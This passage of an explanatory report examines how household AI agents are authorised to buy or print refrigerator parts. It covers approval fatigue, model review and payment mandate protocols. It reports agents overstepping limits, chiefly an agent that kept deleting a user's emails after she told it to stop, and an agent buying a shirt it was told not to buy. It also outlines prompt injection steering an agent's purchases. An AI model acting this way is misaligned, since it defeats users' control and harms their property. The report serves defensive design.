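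Yan interprets the results as a gap between preference and commitment. People may know that they want to decide case by case, but be unwilling or unable to turn that into a firm rule. Choosing "ask" leaves the decision open, although it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never". This interpretation fits the rules people chose well, but the experiment did not test it, and Yan acknowledges that the data can't show why people with rules approved more. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that the assistant was already under control, but their ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably from the other groups', so the study does not support this explanation.

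Not every approval was necessarily a failure of protection. The assistant described each action in plain language and the participant agreed to it, which comes close to consent. Some participants may have liked the idea of travel insurance. The reversals are more worrying. In 56 cases, a participant with an "ask" rule faced an overreach action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They approved it in 24 of those cases, perhaps because they had changed their minds or stopped paying attention.

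The experiment was a scripted simulation that took about 11 minutes, with no real money or data at risk. The four categories were broad, so more specific rules might have drawn fewer "ask" answers. The groups also differed in more than who wrote the rules, so the results compare whole designs. The study is a single-author preprint.

Assignment to the three groups was only partly random, because Yan first assigned people at random and then recruited more for the rules group alone to even up the numbers. In the full sample, the rules group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the first group. The difference was 25 points in the original random sample, but the rules group had only 16 people at that stage. After correction for multiple comparisons, the 20-point difference remained statistically significant, but the 14.5-point difference from model review did not.

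There is fairly good evidence that a set of mostly "ask" rules offers no extra protection. The few "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, though they also blocked 11 actions the tasks required, so this evidence doesn't show that firm rules protect people badly.

### Approval fatigue

Yan's participants each answered at most 18 requests, while someone who uses an agent at work may answer hundreds. People take less care when confirmations become frequent, which is called approval fatigue. Most of the evidence for this comes from software developers, who were among the first to use agents heavily.

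Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee complained that an agent loses its speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the survey's permission questions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and social media. Respondents may also not have noticed their own carelessness, or may not have admitted it.

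Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the permission request on the screen was replaced partway through a programming session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these requests with model review in its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

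Yan's first group refused about 60% of the unwanted actions, far more than the testers did even early in a session. It probably helped that Yan described actions in plain language, whereas the testers had to interpret commands. It probably also helped that seven of Yan's 18 actions were unwanted, because a single dangerous action in a long session, which is what the testers faced, is easier to miss. A household agent could use plain language, but a mistaken order would still be rare among many sensible ones.

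Unclear permission requests also contribute to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and identifies problems with user review as a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the command's effect clear. A similarly unclear request for a household part would be "Pay $14.20 to HomeParts Direct?", with no mention that the part is for a different refrigerator.

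Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how extra requests can reduce safety. The chance that a person catches a dangerous action after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests the person can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the person catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards. In a simulation with 125 programming actions, passing every action to this person let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Passing on only 64% of the actions reduced that to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then ran with no human check.

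Turan says this result follows from assuming that people tire, and did not fit the curve to data from real people. The Anthropic test supports the assumed decline but not the assumed perfect start. The formula also has no term for rest. An owner who approves three parts a month would hardly tire of those requests alone, but may also get requests about groceries, email and travel on the same phone.

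Careless approval also narrows the range of confidence in which the agent should ask. If the owner approved unwanted parts at the 61% rate for the lounge pass, the agent should ask about a returnable bracket only when it is between 44% and 74% sure that the owner wants it. In the earlier calculation, the range was 36% to 83%.

Grouping decisions together could make permission requests more useful. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests, so an owner might examine a monthly list of proposed repairs more closely than a series of notifications. However, users may reject more plans only because plans contain more to disagree with. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests another remedy, which is to plant errors and see whether the user catches them. A household agent could occasionally propose a bracket for the wrong refrigerator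 and cancel the order if the owner approved it, although many owners would find this irritating.

Yan suggests that a system could turn repeated approvals into a narrower rule for the user to confirm. If the owner has approved three water filters, for example, the agent could offer to buy that filter automatically in future. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than stable preferences. An owner who tapped "approve" without reading might confirm the new rule without reading it too, and that one tap would authorise many purchases. The proposal would be safer if the agent made it when the owner is not busy and showed the past orders and their prices.

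### Replacing the human reviewer with a model

A reviewing model doesn't get tired. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company introduced model review for Claude Code in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August. In October it announced that most Claude apps would follow.

A quick filter first flags any action that might be dangerous. The model then reasons about the flagged actions and decides which to block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user takes over the approvals.

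In the test with paid testers, this system blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did less well at recognising the limits of consent. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. In one case, the model took a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. It also sometimes treated approval of an earlier action as permission for a similar one.

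A household's reviewing model could make the same mistake. It might correctly classify a bracket as a final sale but treat "sort out the fridge" as permission to buy it. The figures come from programming, where the worst actions often involve recognisable commands, whereas an order for the wrong bracket looks much like an order for the right one.

### A standing rule for refrigerator parts

Yan's results suggest that the homeowner should use "ask" sparingly and write narrow rules that decide purchases in advance. The draft rules below cover small refrigerator parts. The second column shows what could enforce each line without relying on the agent's judgement.

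| Rule | What could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Buy without asking only the door-shelf bracket, drawer handle and water filter, by the manufacturer's part numbers | A program that compares the order with the list |
| Spend at most $25 per order, including tax and delivery, and $60 a month | The card issuer |
| Buy only if the seller offers a full refund for at least 30 days | A list of approved sellers whose terms the owner has read |
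| Buy no more than one of each part in six months | A record of past orders |
| Never start the printer unless someone at home has checked that the plate is clear | A physical switch on the printer |
| Don't buy anything else, but add it to a list for the owner to read on Sunday | The same program that checks the part numbers |
| End this permission after one year | An expiry date on the card token |

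The Sunday list rule provides much of the protection. In Yan's experiment, people mostly had uncertain cases sent back to them as requests. Here the agent refuses anything unlisted until the owner considers it. A sagging shelf can wait until then, but a leaking pipe would need a separate rule.

How well rules protect users also depends on where they are stored. Shimizu and colleagues found that written policy cards reduced unauthorised purchases by models but did not eliminate them. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent started deleting messages from her inbox after she had told it to "confirm before acting", and continued after she told it to stop. The agent can't ignore the card limit in the draft this way, and some payment systems can enforce limits cryptographically.

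Broad categories are difficult to enforce automatically. Yan also built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories such as "spend" and "delete". When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. It reads a tool's general description, not the details of each use, so it could not distinguish a $14 bracket from a $400 compressor bought through the same checkout. Exact part numbers and prices avoid this problem, although the owner has to look them up first.

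Even a careful rule will miss some cases. Suppose the refrigerator's door-shelf bracket cracks ten months into a two-year warranty. The agent orders the listed part for $14 from an approved seller that offers refunds. It is the first bracket ordered in six months, and the order meets every condition of the rule. But the manufacturer would have sent a bracket for free, and the owner would have refused the purchase if they had remembered the warranty. A confirmation request would have helped only if the agent had checked the warranty and mentioned it.

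The owner cannot list everything that could make a purchase unwelcome. Adding "check the warranty first" would not cover a product recall or a spare bracket in the drawer. The price cap and the refund condition limit the loss even when nobody foresaw the problem. Here the owner can return the bracket and claim a free one, losing some time and perhaps the postage.

The rule can also be too strict. If the manufacturer gives the same bracket a new part number, the agent will not treat it as a permitted purchase. It will put the bracket on the Sunday list instead, which will delay the repair of the sagging shelf by a few days.

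## How a payment proves that the user authorised it

A homeowner's rule about refrigerator parts is safer if the companies that take the order and the money can check it, but most currently don't. An agent using a shop account usually presents an access token, a string of characters that the shop accepts in place of a password. The token gives the agent credential authority but doesn't show that the user wanted a particular purchase.

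Aashis Luitel's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026, from The Conversation) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, and the user disputes the charge. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

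Many websites issue access tokens under OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account on another service without learning the password. A token that the user granted weeks ago for a different task may still permit a purchase today. If the user has told the agent not to buy, that instruction stays with the agent's provider, where the retailer can't see it. The records can also be hard to match afterwards, because the retailer may recognise the provider but not know which agent placed the order, and the payment service may identify the same customer differently.

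Luitel lists five things that would close the gap:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the particular agent and the task
- limits specific to that task
- a link between the records of all the companies involved
- a check before each action
- records that reveal any later alteration

For the shirt, the limits might be that the agent can search for 15 minutes but cannot buy anything or authorise another agent to buy. The user would approve this structured version before the agent started.

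### Google's protocol and its current version

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, supplies several of these pieces for purchases. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, version 0.2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either can be open, setting limits before a cart exists, or closed, authorising one particular cart.

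Older descriptions use different names for the mandates. PYMNTS's launch report, *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, describes an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate. The old intent mandate roughly corresponds to today's open mandates, and the cart mandate to a closed checkout mandate.

Google no longer develops AP2 alone. On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed the protocol and that Mastercard had contributed a related framework called Verifiable Intent. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced version 0.2 of AP2 at the same time. This version lets an agent pay while the user is absent.

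AP2 is still not a finished standard after the donation. A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will review and further develop both contributions. AP2's sample agents use mock payment providers, so they show the sequence of steps but not how well it works with real shops and money.

### From the cart to the receipt

The simpler case is a purchase that the owner approves in person. It has six steps:

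1. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs it digitally to confirm the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate for that cart.
3. A "trusted surface" shows both to the owner. This is a screen that no language model controls, such as a digital wallet or a separate part of the agent's app. The owner approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates.
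4. The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as the owner's digital wallet. The provider checks it and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
6. The merchant and its payment processor each return a signed receipt.

A hash, which is a short code computed from a document's contents, links these records. Changing even one digit of the price changes the hash. Both mandates contain the hash of the signed cart, so an agent can't get approval for a $14 bracket and attach it to a $140 order.

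An owner who will be absent signs open mandates in advance. These contain the limits and the agent's public key, which lets others recognise the agent's signature. The agent later finds a product, gets a signed cart from the merchant and signs the closed mandates itself. It then presents the open and closed mandates together. The merchant checks the items and the seller, while the credential provider checks the amount and the other payment limits.

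AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires ordinary program code to carry out these checks, even at a company that uses a language model for other work. If the code encounters a kind of limit it doesn't recognise, it must treat that limit as violated. A merchant that can't tell whether a cart meets the limits may ask the owner to approve the cart directly.

The split between the two mandates also protects the owner's privacy. The price cap belongs in the payment mandate because a seller who learned that the owner would pay $25 could charge $25 for a $14 bracket. However, a merchant that processes its own payments would still see the cap.

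Under these rules, the order for the shirt would fail because the user had signed no mandate for it. Fortune's headline describes Google's system as "no help" with purchases the user didn't approve, which is too harsh for shops that require mandates but fair for many others. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, applies mandates only where both the business and the agent's platform declare support for them. If the agent also has access to an ordinary shop account with a saved card, it can still buy the shirt there without a mandate.

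### Whose signature is on the mandate

AP2 allows a mandate "signed by the user" to be signed in two ways. In one, the user has a digital credential from an issuer such as a bank and approves the mandate with a key linked to that credential. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after its app has obtained the user's approval. The mandate then doesn't carry the user's own signature, and merchants rely on the company's assurance that the user approved.

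The second arrangement is easier to set up, since the owner needs no credential beforehand, but it gives the owner weaker evidence. If a faulty app signed without asking the owner, the mandate would look exactly like a genuine one, and a merchant could reasonably rely on it. But in a dispute between the owner and the agent's provider over whether the owner agreed, the main evidence would be the provider's own signature.

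AP2 requires providers to keep the signing key where the agent cannot access it. It also lets one company fill several or all roles, so the same firm could run the agent, display the approval screen and hold the card details. Each extra role a company takes on leaves fewer independent parties to notice a mistake.

Merchants and payment companies have their own reasons to want these records. UCP describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds. The owner also benefits when a check blocks a bad order, but the business could use the same records against an owner who regrets a purchase and disputes it.

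### A mandate for the refrigerator bracket

Suppose the shelf has sagged for a week, and the owner is about to leave on a two-week trip. The owner signs a mandate on 1 December that lets the agent order one bracket if it concludes that the old one is worn. The mandate sets the following limits, given here in plain language.

| Limit | What the owner signs | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Part | One door-shelf bracket, part number DB-2047 | The merchant |
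| Seller | The manufacturer's online shop | The merchant and the credential provider |
| Price | At most $25, including tax and delivery | The credential provider |
| Expiry | 15 December | The merchant and the credential provider |
| Number of uses | One | The agent's software and, if it chooses to, the credential provider |
| Agent | Only the household's agent, identified by its key | The merchant and the credential provider |

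On 6 December the agent assembles a cart with a $14 bracket, $5 for delivery and $1.40 in tax. The total is $20.40, the part number and seller match, and the mandate hasn't expired. Every check passes, and the manufacturer ships the bracket.

If the agent chooses express delivery instead, the total comes to $28.40. The merchant's check would still pass, because the checkout mandate covers the part and the seller but not the price. The order fails because the credential provider checks the total against the $25 cap, refuses to release a payment token and returns a signed error. The agent can then try again with standard delivery or ask the owner to approve the higher price.

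The third order has the same part, seller, date and price ($20.40) as the first. But before leaving, the owner tightened a loose screw and the shelf stopped sagging. The owner forgot to tell the agent, which is still relying on last week's photograph. Every check passes and an unwanted bracket arrives. No company could have told the two orders apart, because they differ only in whether the owner had tightened a screw in the kitchen.

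The mandate may even weaken the owner's complaint, because under AP2 card networks are meant to compare a disputed purchase with what the user signed, and here the two match exactly. Who bears the loss then depends on the card network's rules and the law, which the protocol does not change.

A draft submitted to the IETF, a body that sets internet standards, addresses part of this problem for Verifiable Intent. It is an individual proposal, not a standard. The framework's limits cover what the agent buys, from whom and for how much. The draft proposes adding limits on outside conditions at the moment of purchase, such as whether a venue is open or an account has money in it. In principle, "the shelf still sags" could be such a condition, but somebody would have to certify it. The agent's own photograph would be poor proof, because the check is supposed to test the agent's judgement.

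A shorter expiry helps because less can change before the agent buys. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample open mandates in its documentation last one hour. A one-hour mandate for the bracket would make the third order unlikely, but the owner would have to sign it shortly before the purchase, when they could almost as easily approve the actual cart.

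Ordinary code can check the price cap reliably only if everyone who writes that code uses the same unit, and AP2 is inconsistent about units. Its definition of a price range calls for whole cents, so $25 is written as 2500, but the example beside it gives the maximum as 100.50. The separate limit on total spending also uses decimals. If one company's program wrote a $25 cap as 2500 and another's read that as dollars, the owner would have authorised a bracket costing up to $2,500.

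### Replay, duplicate orders and total limits

Replay means sending a valid message again to repeat its effect. Someone who copied the owner's approval might try to use it for another order. AP2 makes this difficult. A closed mandate contains the hash of one cart, so it is valid only for that cart. A thief can't use an open mandate without the agent's private signing key. If someone submits the same cart twice, the merchant can recognise the duplicate.

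Duplicate orders that the agent itself creates are harder to catch. If it gets no reply to an order and assembles a second cart, that cart has a new hash. Each order is for one bracket at $20.40 and is within every limit when checked separately, so the household could receive two brackets.

The mandate therefore has to be single-use, and something has to enforce that. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate until it has a signed receipt showing a rejection. If no receipt arrives, the agent must wait. If the first order failed and its receipt was lost, the shelf would sag until the owner came home, but that is a smaller problem than duplicate orders of brackets.

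The agent's own software is mostly responsible for enforcing this rule. AP2 suggests that ordinary code inspect each closed mandate before signing it, and requires that the language model cannot tamper with the receipts. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping orders, but the protocol doesn't require them to. The main responsibility seems to belong with credential providers instead, because a provider can see every payment it approves under a mandate, while each shop sees only its own orders. If the owner had listed five sellers and the agent ordered from all of them at once, every shop would see one valid order, and the owner could pay up to $125 under a mandate with a $25 cap.

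A single-use payment mandate does not suit a part such as a water filter, which the owner might want the agent to buy repeatedly. For these purchases, AP2 can limit how often and how many times the agent may reuse a mandate, for example once a month for up to 12 purchases, and can also set a total budget. Without a budget, a $25 cap on each order would allow $300 over those 12 months. With a $60 budget, the agent could make two purchases at $22 each, but a third would bring the total to $66 and fail.

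The owner needs both a budget and a cap on each order, because a budget alone would let the agent spend the whole $60 on one overpriced filter, and a per-order cap alone would still allow the order-splitting in Plunkett's PayBench scenario. Someone also has to keep a running total of spending against the budget. AP2's rule adds each approved payment to that total but has no step for subtracting refunds. If the owner returned a $22 filter, its price could still count against the budget, using up more than a third of it.

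AP2 version 0.2 fits the previous section's standing rule for brackets, drawer handles and water filters less well. A single cart has to contain everything that the open checkout mandate lists, in the right quantities, so a cart with only the bracket would not satisfy a mandate that required all three parts. If the owner listed the parts as alternatives, the agent could buy only one of the three. The owner would need three mandates to cover each part separately. According to AP2's documentation, later extensions could split a mandate across several carts, provided their designers consider how to prevent duplicate orders.

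### A manipulated agent with a valid mandate

An attacker who can influence an agent can misuse the mandate it holds without stealing it. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where an agent will read it, such as on a product page, and the model treats the text as an instruction. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent this and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The signatures therefore limit the damage if the agent chooses badly, but don't certify that it chose well.

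If the single-use rule holds, the worst result under the bracket mandate is one unnecessary bracket from the manufacturer for $25 or less. If the owner had instead signed a mandate for a long list of refrigerator parts from dozens of sellers, at up to $200, a dishonest seller on the list could steer the agent towards its own $190 compressor relay, and the order would pass every check. The cryptography is equally strong in both cases, so the difference in protection comes from how narrowly the owner set the limits.

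An attacker might do better to influence the agent before the owner signs anything. The agent drafts the mandate, so a manipulated agent could propose a higher cap or extra sellers. The trusted surface then shows the real terms to the owner, who has to notice that something is wrong. Anthropic's test with swapped commands suggests that many people wouldn't. If they approve the mandate without reading it, their signature is genuine even though they didn't choose the terms.

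AP2 stores both a product's identifier and its title, but the merchant's check compares only the identifier. An owner who signed an approval for a "door-shelf bracket" would be relying on the part number beside it to refer to that part. An approval screen could reduce the risk of a mismatch by showing the manufacturer's catalogue description for that number instead of the agent's.

The mandate also has no standard field for the reason for the purchase. Its fields record the part, the seller and the payment, but not the photograph that led the agent to diagnose wear or the owner's original words. An investigator could prove that the order was within the limits without being able to tell whether the agent had any grounds for placing it.

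### What the other protocols prove

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a version 0.1 draft developed with Google, is the framework most similar to AP2. It describes three layers of signed records. In the first, which lasts about a year, a credential provider links the user's identity and card to a key on the user's device. The user signs the second layer, which contains either a final purchase or a set of limits. If the user set limits, the agent signs the third layer when it buys. That layer lasts about five minutes and has two parts, one for the payment network and one for the merchant. A shared hash shows that both parts refer to the same cart.

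AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent overlap. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates consent, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. But AP2's mandates are also signed evidence, and Verifiable Intent has its own list of limits on items, sellers and amounts. One clear difference is that Verifiable Intent starts from a credential held on the user's device, whereas AP2 also accepts the agent provider's signature.

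Mastercard lists "automated replenishment" among the uses of Verifiable Intent, but the limits a user sets in advance last between 24 hours and 30 days. The homeowner's one-year rule would therefore need 13 signatures to cover the year. Owners might sign these renewals as carelessly as they sign other frequent requests. The agent could instead ask for a mandate only when a part shows signs of wear, so that the owner would sign less often and with better information.

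Mastercard also says that programs can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant when the agent buys. Details such as the product's name, brand, colour and size only provide context, so an instruction that the bracket must be white would not block the purchase of a grey one. The framework does not cover dispute resolution.

OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 alongside Instant Checkout. As first published, it lets a platform such as ChatGPT pass a merchant a payment token that works only for that merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The merchant can therefore be confident that it will receive the money, and a thief could do little with the token elsewhere. But the user approves the purchase inside the platform without signing a separate statement of what they wanted, so the merchant has to trust that the approval happened.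 If the platform's agent ignored an instruction not to buy a shirt, the merchant could not tell from a valid token.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, mainly helps merchants to recognise agents. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a published key. Each signature is valid only briefly and for one site, which makes it hard to replay. This could solve a problem for the household, because many retailers block software that they can't identify. But a recognised agent may still be buying the wrong bracket. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, an anonymous comparison, likewise distinguishes Visa's check that an agent is authentic from AP2's record of what the user authorised.

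| Record | What it shows | Who relies on it | What it leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth access token | The agent may use the account | The shop | That the user wanted any purchase |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | The platform may charge up to a set amount at one merchant | The merchant and its payment company | What the user told the agent |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol signature | A recognised agent sent the request | The merchant | The limits the user set |
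| AP2 mandates | The order is within limits signed by the user or the agent's provider | The merchant and the payment companies | That the user still wanted it and, if the provider signed, that it really asked |
| Verifiable Intent record | The order is within limits signed on the user's device | The merchant and the payment network | That the user still wanted it |

These protocols can work together. A shop might use Visa's signature to admit the household's agent and an AP2 mandate to decide whether to accept its order. None of the five records would have prevented the unwanted bracket order.

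### Authority limited to a task

Replacing a part doesn't always involve a payment. If the agent prints a bracket at home, no merchant checks a mandate and no card provider can refuse the transaction. A more general approach is to limit the agent's access to each service it uses, whether or not the service takes payment.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and a related sign-in standard, OpenID Connect, to show that a user authorised an agent's action. The design uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, links the other two and states what the agent may do for that user and under what conditions. A service that receives all three can check who is responsible for the agent and whether the requested action is within its authority. An ordinary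 access token often lets the service check only the second, and only against a broad permission such as "may use this account".

South and colleagues also suggest translating users' instructions from ordinary language into structured permissions that a person can review. Luitel recommends the same step for the shirt, and it carries the same risk of mistranslation. "Replace parts when they wear out" might become permission to order any part for any appliance. A signed delegation token would then prove only that the user had delegated the mistranslated permission. Their proposal leaves open how well ordinary users would spot a bad translation.

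Some companies already offer narrower access of this kind. Auth0, which sells login systems to businesses, describes a design in which the agent receives a pass after the shopper approves a cart. The pass covers only that transaction and expires quickly. By default, Shopify's shopping app, Shop, only lets a personal agent prepare a checkout for the user to review. To let the agent place orders, the user has to grant that permission separately and set a spending limit. Auth0's design would have kept Luitel's agent from buying the shirt, and so would Shop's default setting. But Shop's spending limit restricts the amount, not the item, so an agent given $50 for a bracket could spend it on something else.

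The same idea would work for a printer. The owner could sign a permission for one print of one bracket file, in a named plastic, before Friday. The printer's software would reject a different file, a second copy or a job that arrived on Saturday. To stop stale jobs like Bambu Lab's, it would have to check the date when printing starts, not only when the job joins the queue. According to AP2's documentation, others can define new types of mandate, and its authorisation model could apply beyond payments. A print mandate would still not show that the plate was clear or that the bracket was strong enough for the shelf.

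## How a mistaken order or print is stopped and undone

A household can often undo the purchase of an unwanted bracket, but the cost depends on when somebody notices. In the previous section's example, the agent placed a $20.40 order on 6 December, while the owner was travelling and after a tightened screw had already fixed the sag.

Suppose the seller holds each order for 24 hours, delivers on 9 December and accepts returns of unused parts for 30 days. It refunds the part and the tax but not the $5 delivery charge, and posting the bracket back costs $6.

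| Stage | Who could notice | What the owner can still undo | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent orders | A program that insists on a recent photograph, or the owner if the agent asks | Everything | A short delay |
| Cancellation window, to 7 December | The owner, if they read the notice in time | The whole order | A minute's attention |
| After dispatch, to 9 December | The owner, from a delivery message | Often nothing until the parcel arrives | $11 |
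| After delivery, to 8 January | Whoever opens the parcel | The purchase, by returning the part | $11 and a trip to the post office |
| After installation | Perhaps nobody | The fitting, if the old bracket still exists | $20.40 |

In this case the return period protects the owner better than the cancellation window, because the owner gets home on 15 December with 24 days left to return the bracket. An agent with access to the owner's calendar could choose sellers whose return period extends past the end of the trip. The owner may also have a legal right to withdraw or seek a chargeback, but that doesn't justify careless ordering by the agent.

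If an agent orders a replacement for a shelf bracket that isn't worn, the mistake is hardest to notice after installation, because the shelf was level before and still is. Keeping the old bracket until the return period ends costs nothing, and lets the owner check it for wear or refit it if the new one is worse.

### What silence during a veto window shows

Either the seller or the agent's own software can hold an order during the veto window, the time in which the owner can object. A hold by the agent's software works with any seller, although the price may change in the meantime. Ordinary program code should enforce this hold so that the language model can't shorten it.

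The notice has to include the details the owner needs to spot a mistake. "Your order is confirmed" doesn't explain why the agent ordered the part. A better notice would read: "Door-shelf bracket, $20.40 with delivery. Reason: sagging shelf in a photograph from 29 November. Cancel free until 6 p.m. tomorrow. After that, a return costs about $11." The date matters most here because the owner tightened the shelf's loose screw after the agent took the photograph, and so can tell that the shelf may not need a new bracket.

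If the owner doesn't reply, the agent learns something only to the extent that the owner would have objected to a bad order. Let w be the chance, before the notice, that the owner wants the bracket. Let v be the chance that they would see the notice in time and cancel an unwanted order. If they never cancel a wanted one, then

P(wanted | silence) = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − v))

Suppose there is an 80% chance (w) that the owner wants an order, and the owner has 24 hours to object. If the owner would object to an unwanted order 90% of the time (v), silence raises the estimate that the order is wanted to 98%. If v is 30%, silence raises it only to 85%, and if the owner is on a flight for the whole 24 hours, it stays at 80%. An owner who reads the notice may still fail to object. One who reads 90% of notices but lets through 40% of the unwanted orders they read about has a v of 54%, and silence then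 raises the estimate to 90%.

People let unwanted actions through even when they have to respond, as Yan's participants often did, and doing nothing takes less thought than approving. The agent also shouldn't count twenty unanswered notices as twenty approvals, because the user may have muted the app and missed them all.

A veto window gives the owner a chance to object, provided that the notice arrives and the cancel button works. The owner's silence does not show that they read the notice or agreed to the order, so any consent has to come from an earlier decision to accept the arrangement.

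The window can still be useful. In the earlier scoring, a wanted purchase was worth 20 points, an unwanted returnable one lost 30, and a question cost 3. Suppose a notice costs 1 point and cancelling is free:

Buy unless vetoed: 20p − 30(1 − p)(1 − v) − 1

If the owner catches 60% of unwanted orders, a veto window is the best option when the agent is between 83% and 94% sure that the owner wants the part. Below that range, the agent should ask and wait for an answer. Above it, the notice isn't worth the interruption. For a final sale, where a mistake loses 300 points, the range shrinks to between 98.3% and 99.4%. With the other point values unchanged, a veto window can be the best choice only if the owner would catch more than a third of unwanted orders, however many points a mistake loses. The comparison assumes that the owner eventually answers a question correctly, which is reasonable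 for a sagging shelf because the question can wait until the owner lands.

### Final sales, repair visits and finished prints

If the bracket is a final sale, the owner can only take a compensating action once the cancellation window closes. This is a new step that makes up for some of the harm without undoing the original order. They might keep the bracket as a spare, or sell it for $8 and reduce the loss to $12.40. The agent shouldn't treat the owner's silence as consent to a final-sale order.

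A repair visit follows a different schedule. Suppose the agent books a technician for two weeks' time, and the firm allows free cancellation until the day before and then charges $80. A second notice shortly before the deadline is therefore more useful than one on the day of booking. A late cancellation also wastes a slot that another customer could have used. Once the technician has done the work, the customer cannot return the labour.

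A finished print can't be returned to a seller, and the plastic and printing time can't be recovered. Stopping a print halfway saves some plastic but leaves an incomplete part. An irreversible action can still do little harm. If a bracket costs $3 to print and returning a purchased one costs $11, throwing away a mistaken print is cheaper than returning a mistaken purchase. An agent that judged orders only by whether it could undo them would therefore be too cautious about cheap prints.

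A faulty print can do more damage once somebody installs it. Throwing away a weak bracket wastes $3, but installing it under a row of glass bottles may break several of them. Confirmation is therefore more valuable before installation than before printing, although someone still has to check that the printer's plate is clear before the job starts.

### Limiting repeat orders

A single false reading can cause repeated purchases. Suppose heavy bottles make the shelf sag, and the agent orders a bracket every week because every week's photograph shows the same sag. At $20.40 each, the brackets would cost $1,060.80 a year. The $25 limit on each order would not stop these orders. A $60 monthly budget would still allow two brackets a month, or $489.60 a year. A limit of one bracket every six months would reduce the total to $40.80.

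Unique order numbers catch only repeats of the same request, such as Bambu Lab's duplicate print jobs. They don't solve this problem. The agent makes a new decision each week, so each order has a new number and looks legitimate.

The agent should also check whether a replacement has helped. If the shelf still sags with a new bracket, the first diagnosis was most likely wrong. The sensor described earlier catches 95% of worn parts and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. If a new bracket has a 0.1% chance of wearing out in a given week, only about 5% of alarms about it are genuine. The true figure is probably lower, because whatever caused the first false alarm may still be there. If one replacement doesn't clear the alarm, the agent should stop ordering and tell the owner.

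The limit has to cover all attempts to fix the same fault. Otherwise an agent that has used up its one purchase from the manufacturer could buy a copy elsewhere or print one. A card issuer would see both purchases but not the print, so the household needs its own record of everything the agent has ordered or made. A refund should put money back into the budget but shouldn't reset the count of attempts, or the agent could order and return the same bracket indefinitely.

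Repeat limits also block some genuine orders. If two brackets on a shelf wear out within a month of each other, the second replacement has to wait for the owner's approval.

### The deleted inbox

The safety researcher Yan mentions is Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, ending her instruction with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began clearing the inbox anyway and kept deleting email after she told it to stop.

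The primary account is Yue's post of 23 February, which Willison (2026) reproduces with a description of her screenshot. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Then, at one-minute intervals, she told it not to do that, told it to stop, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept running commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" for old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails by the time she killed its processes.

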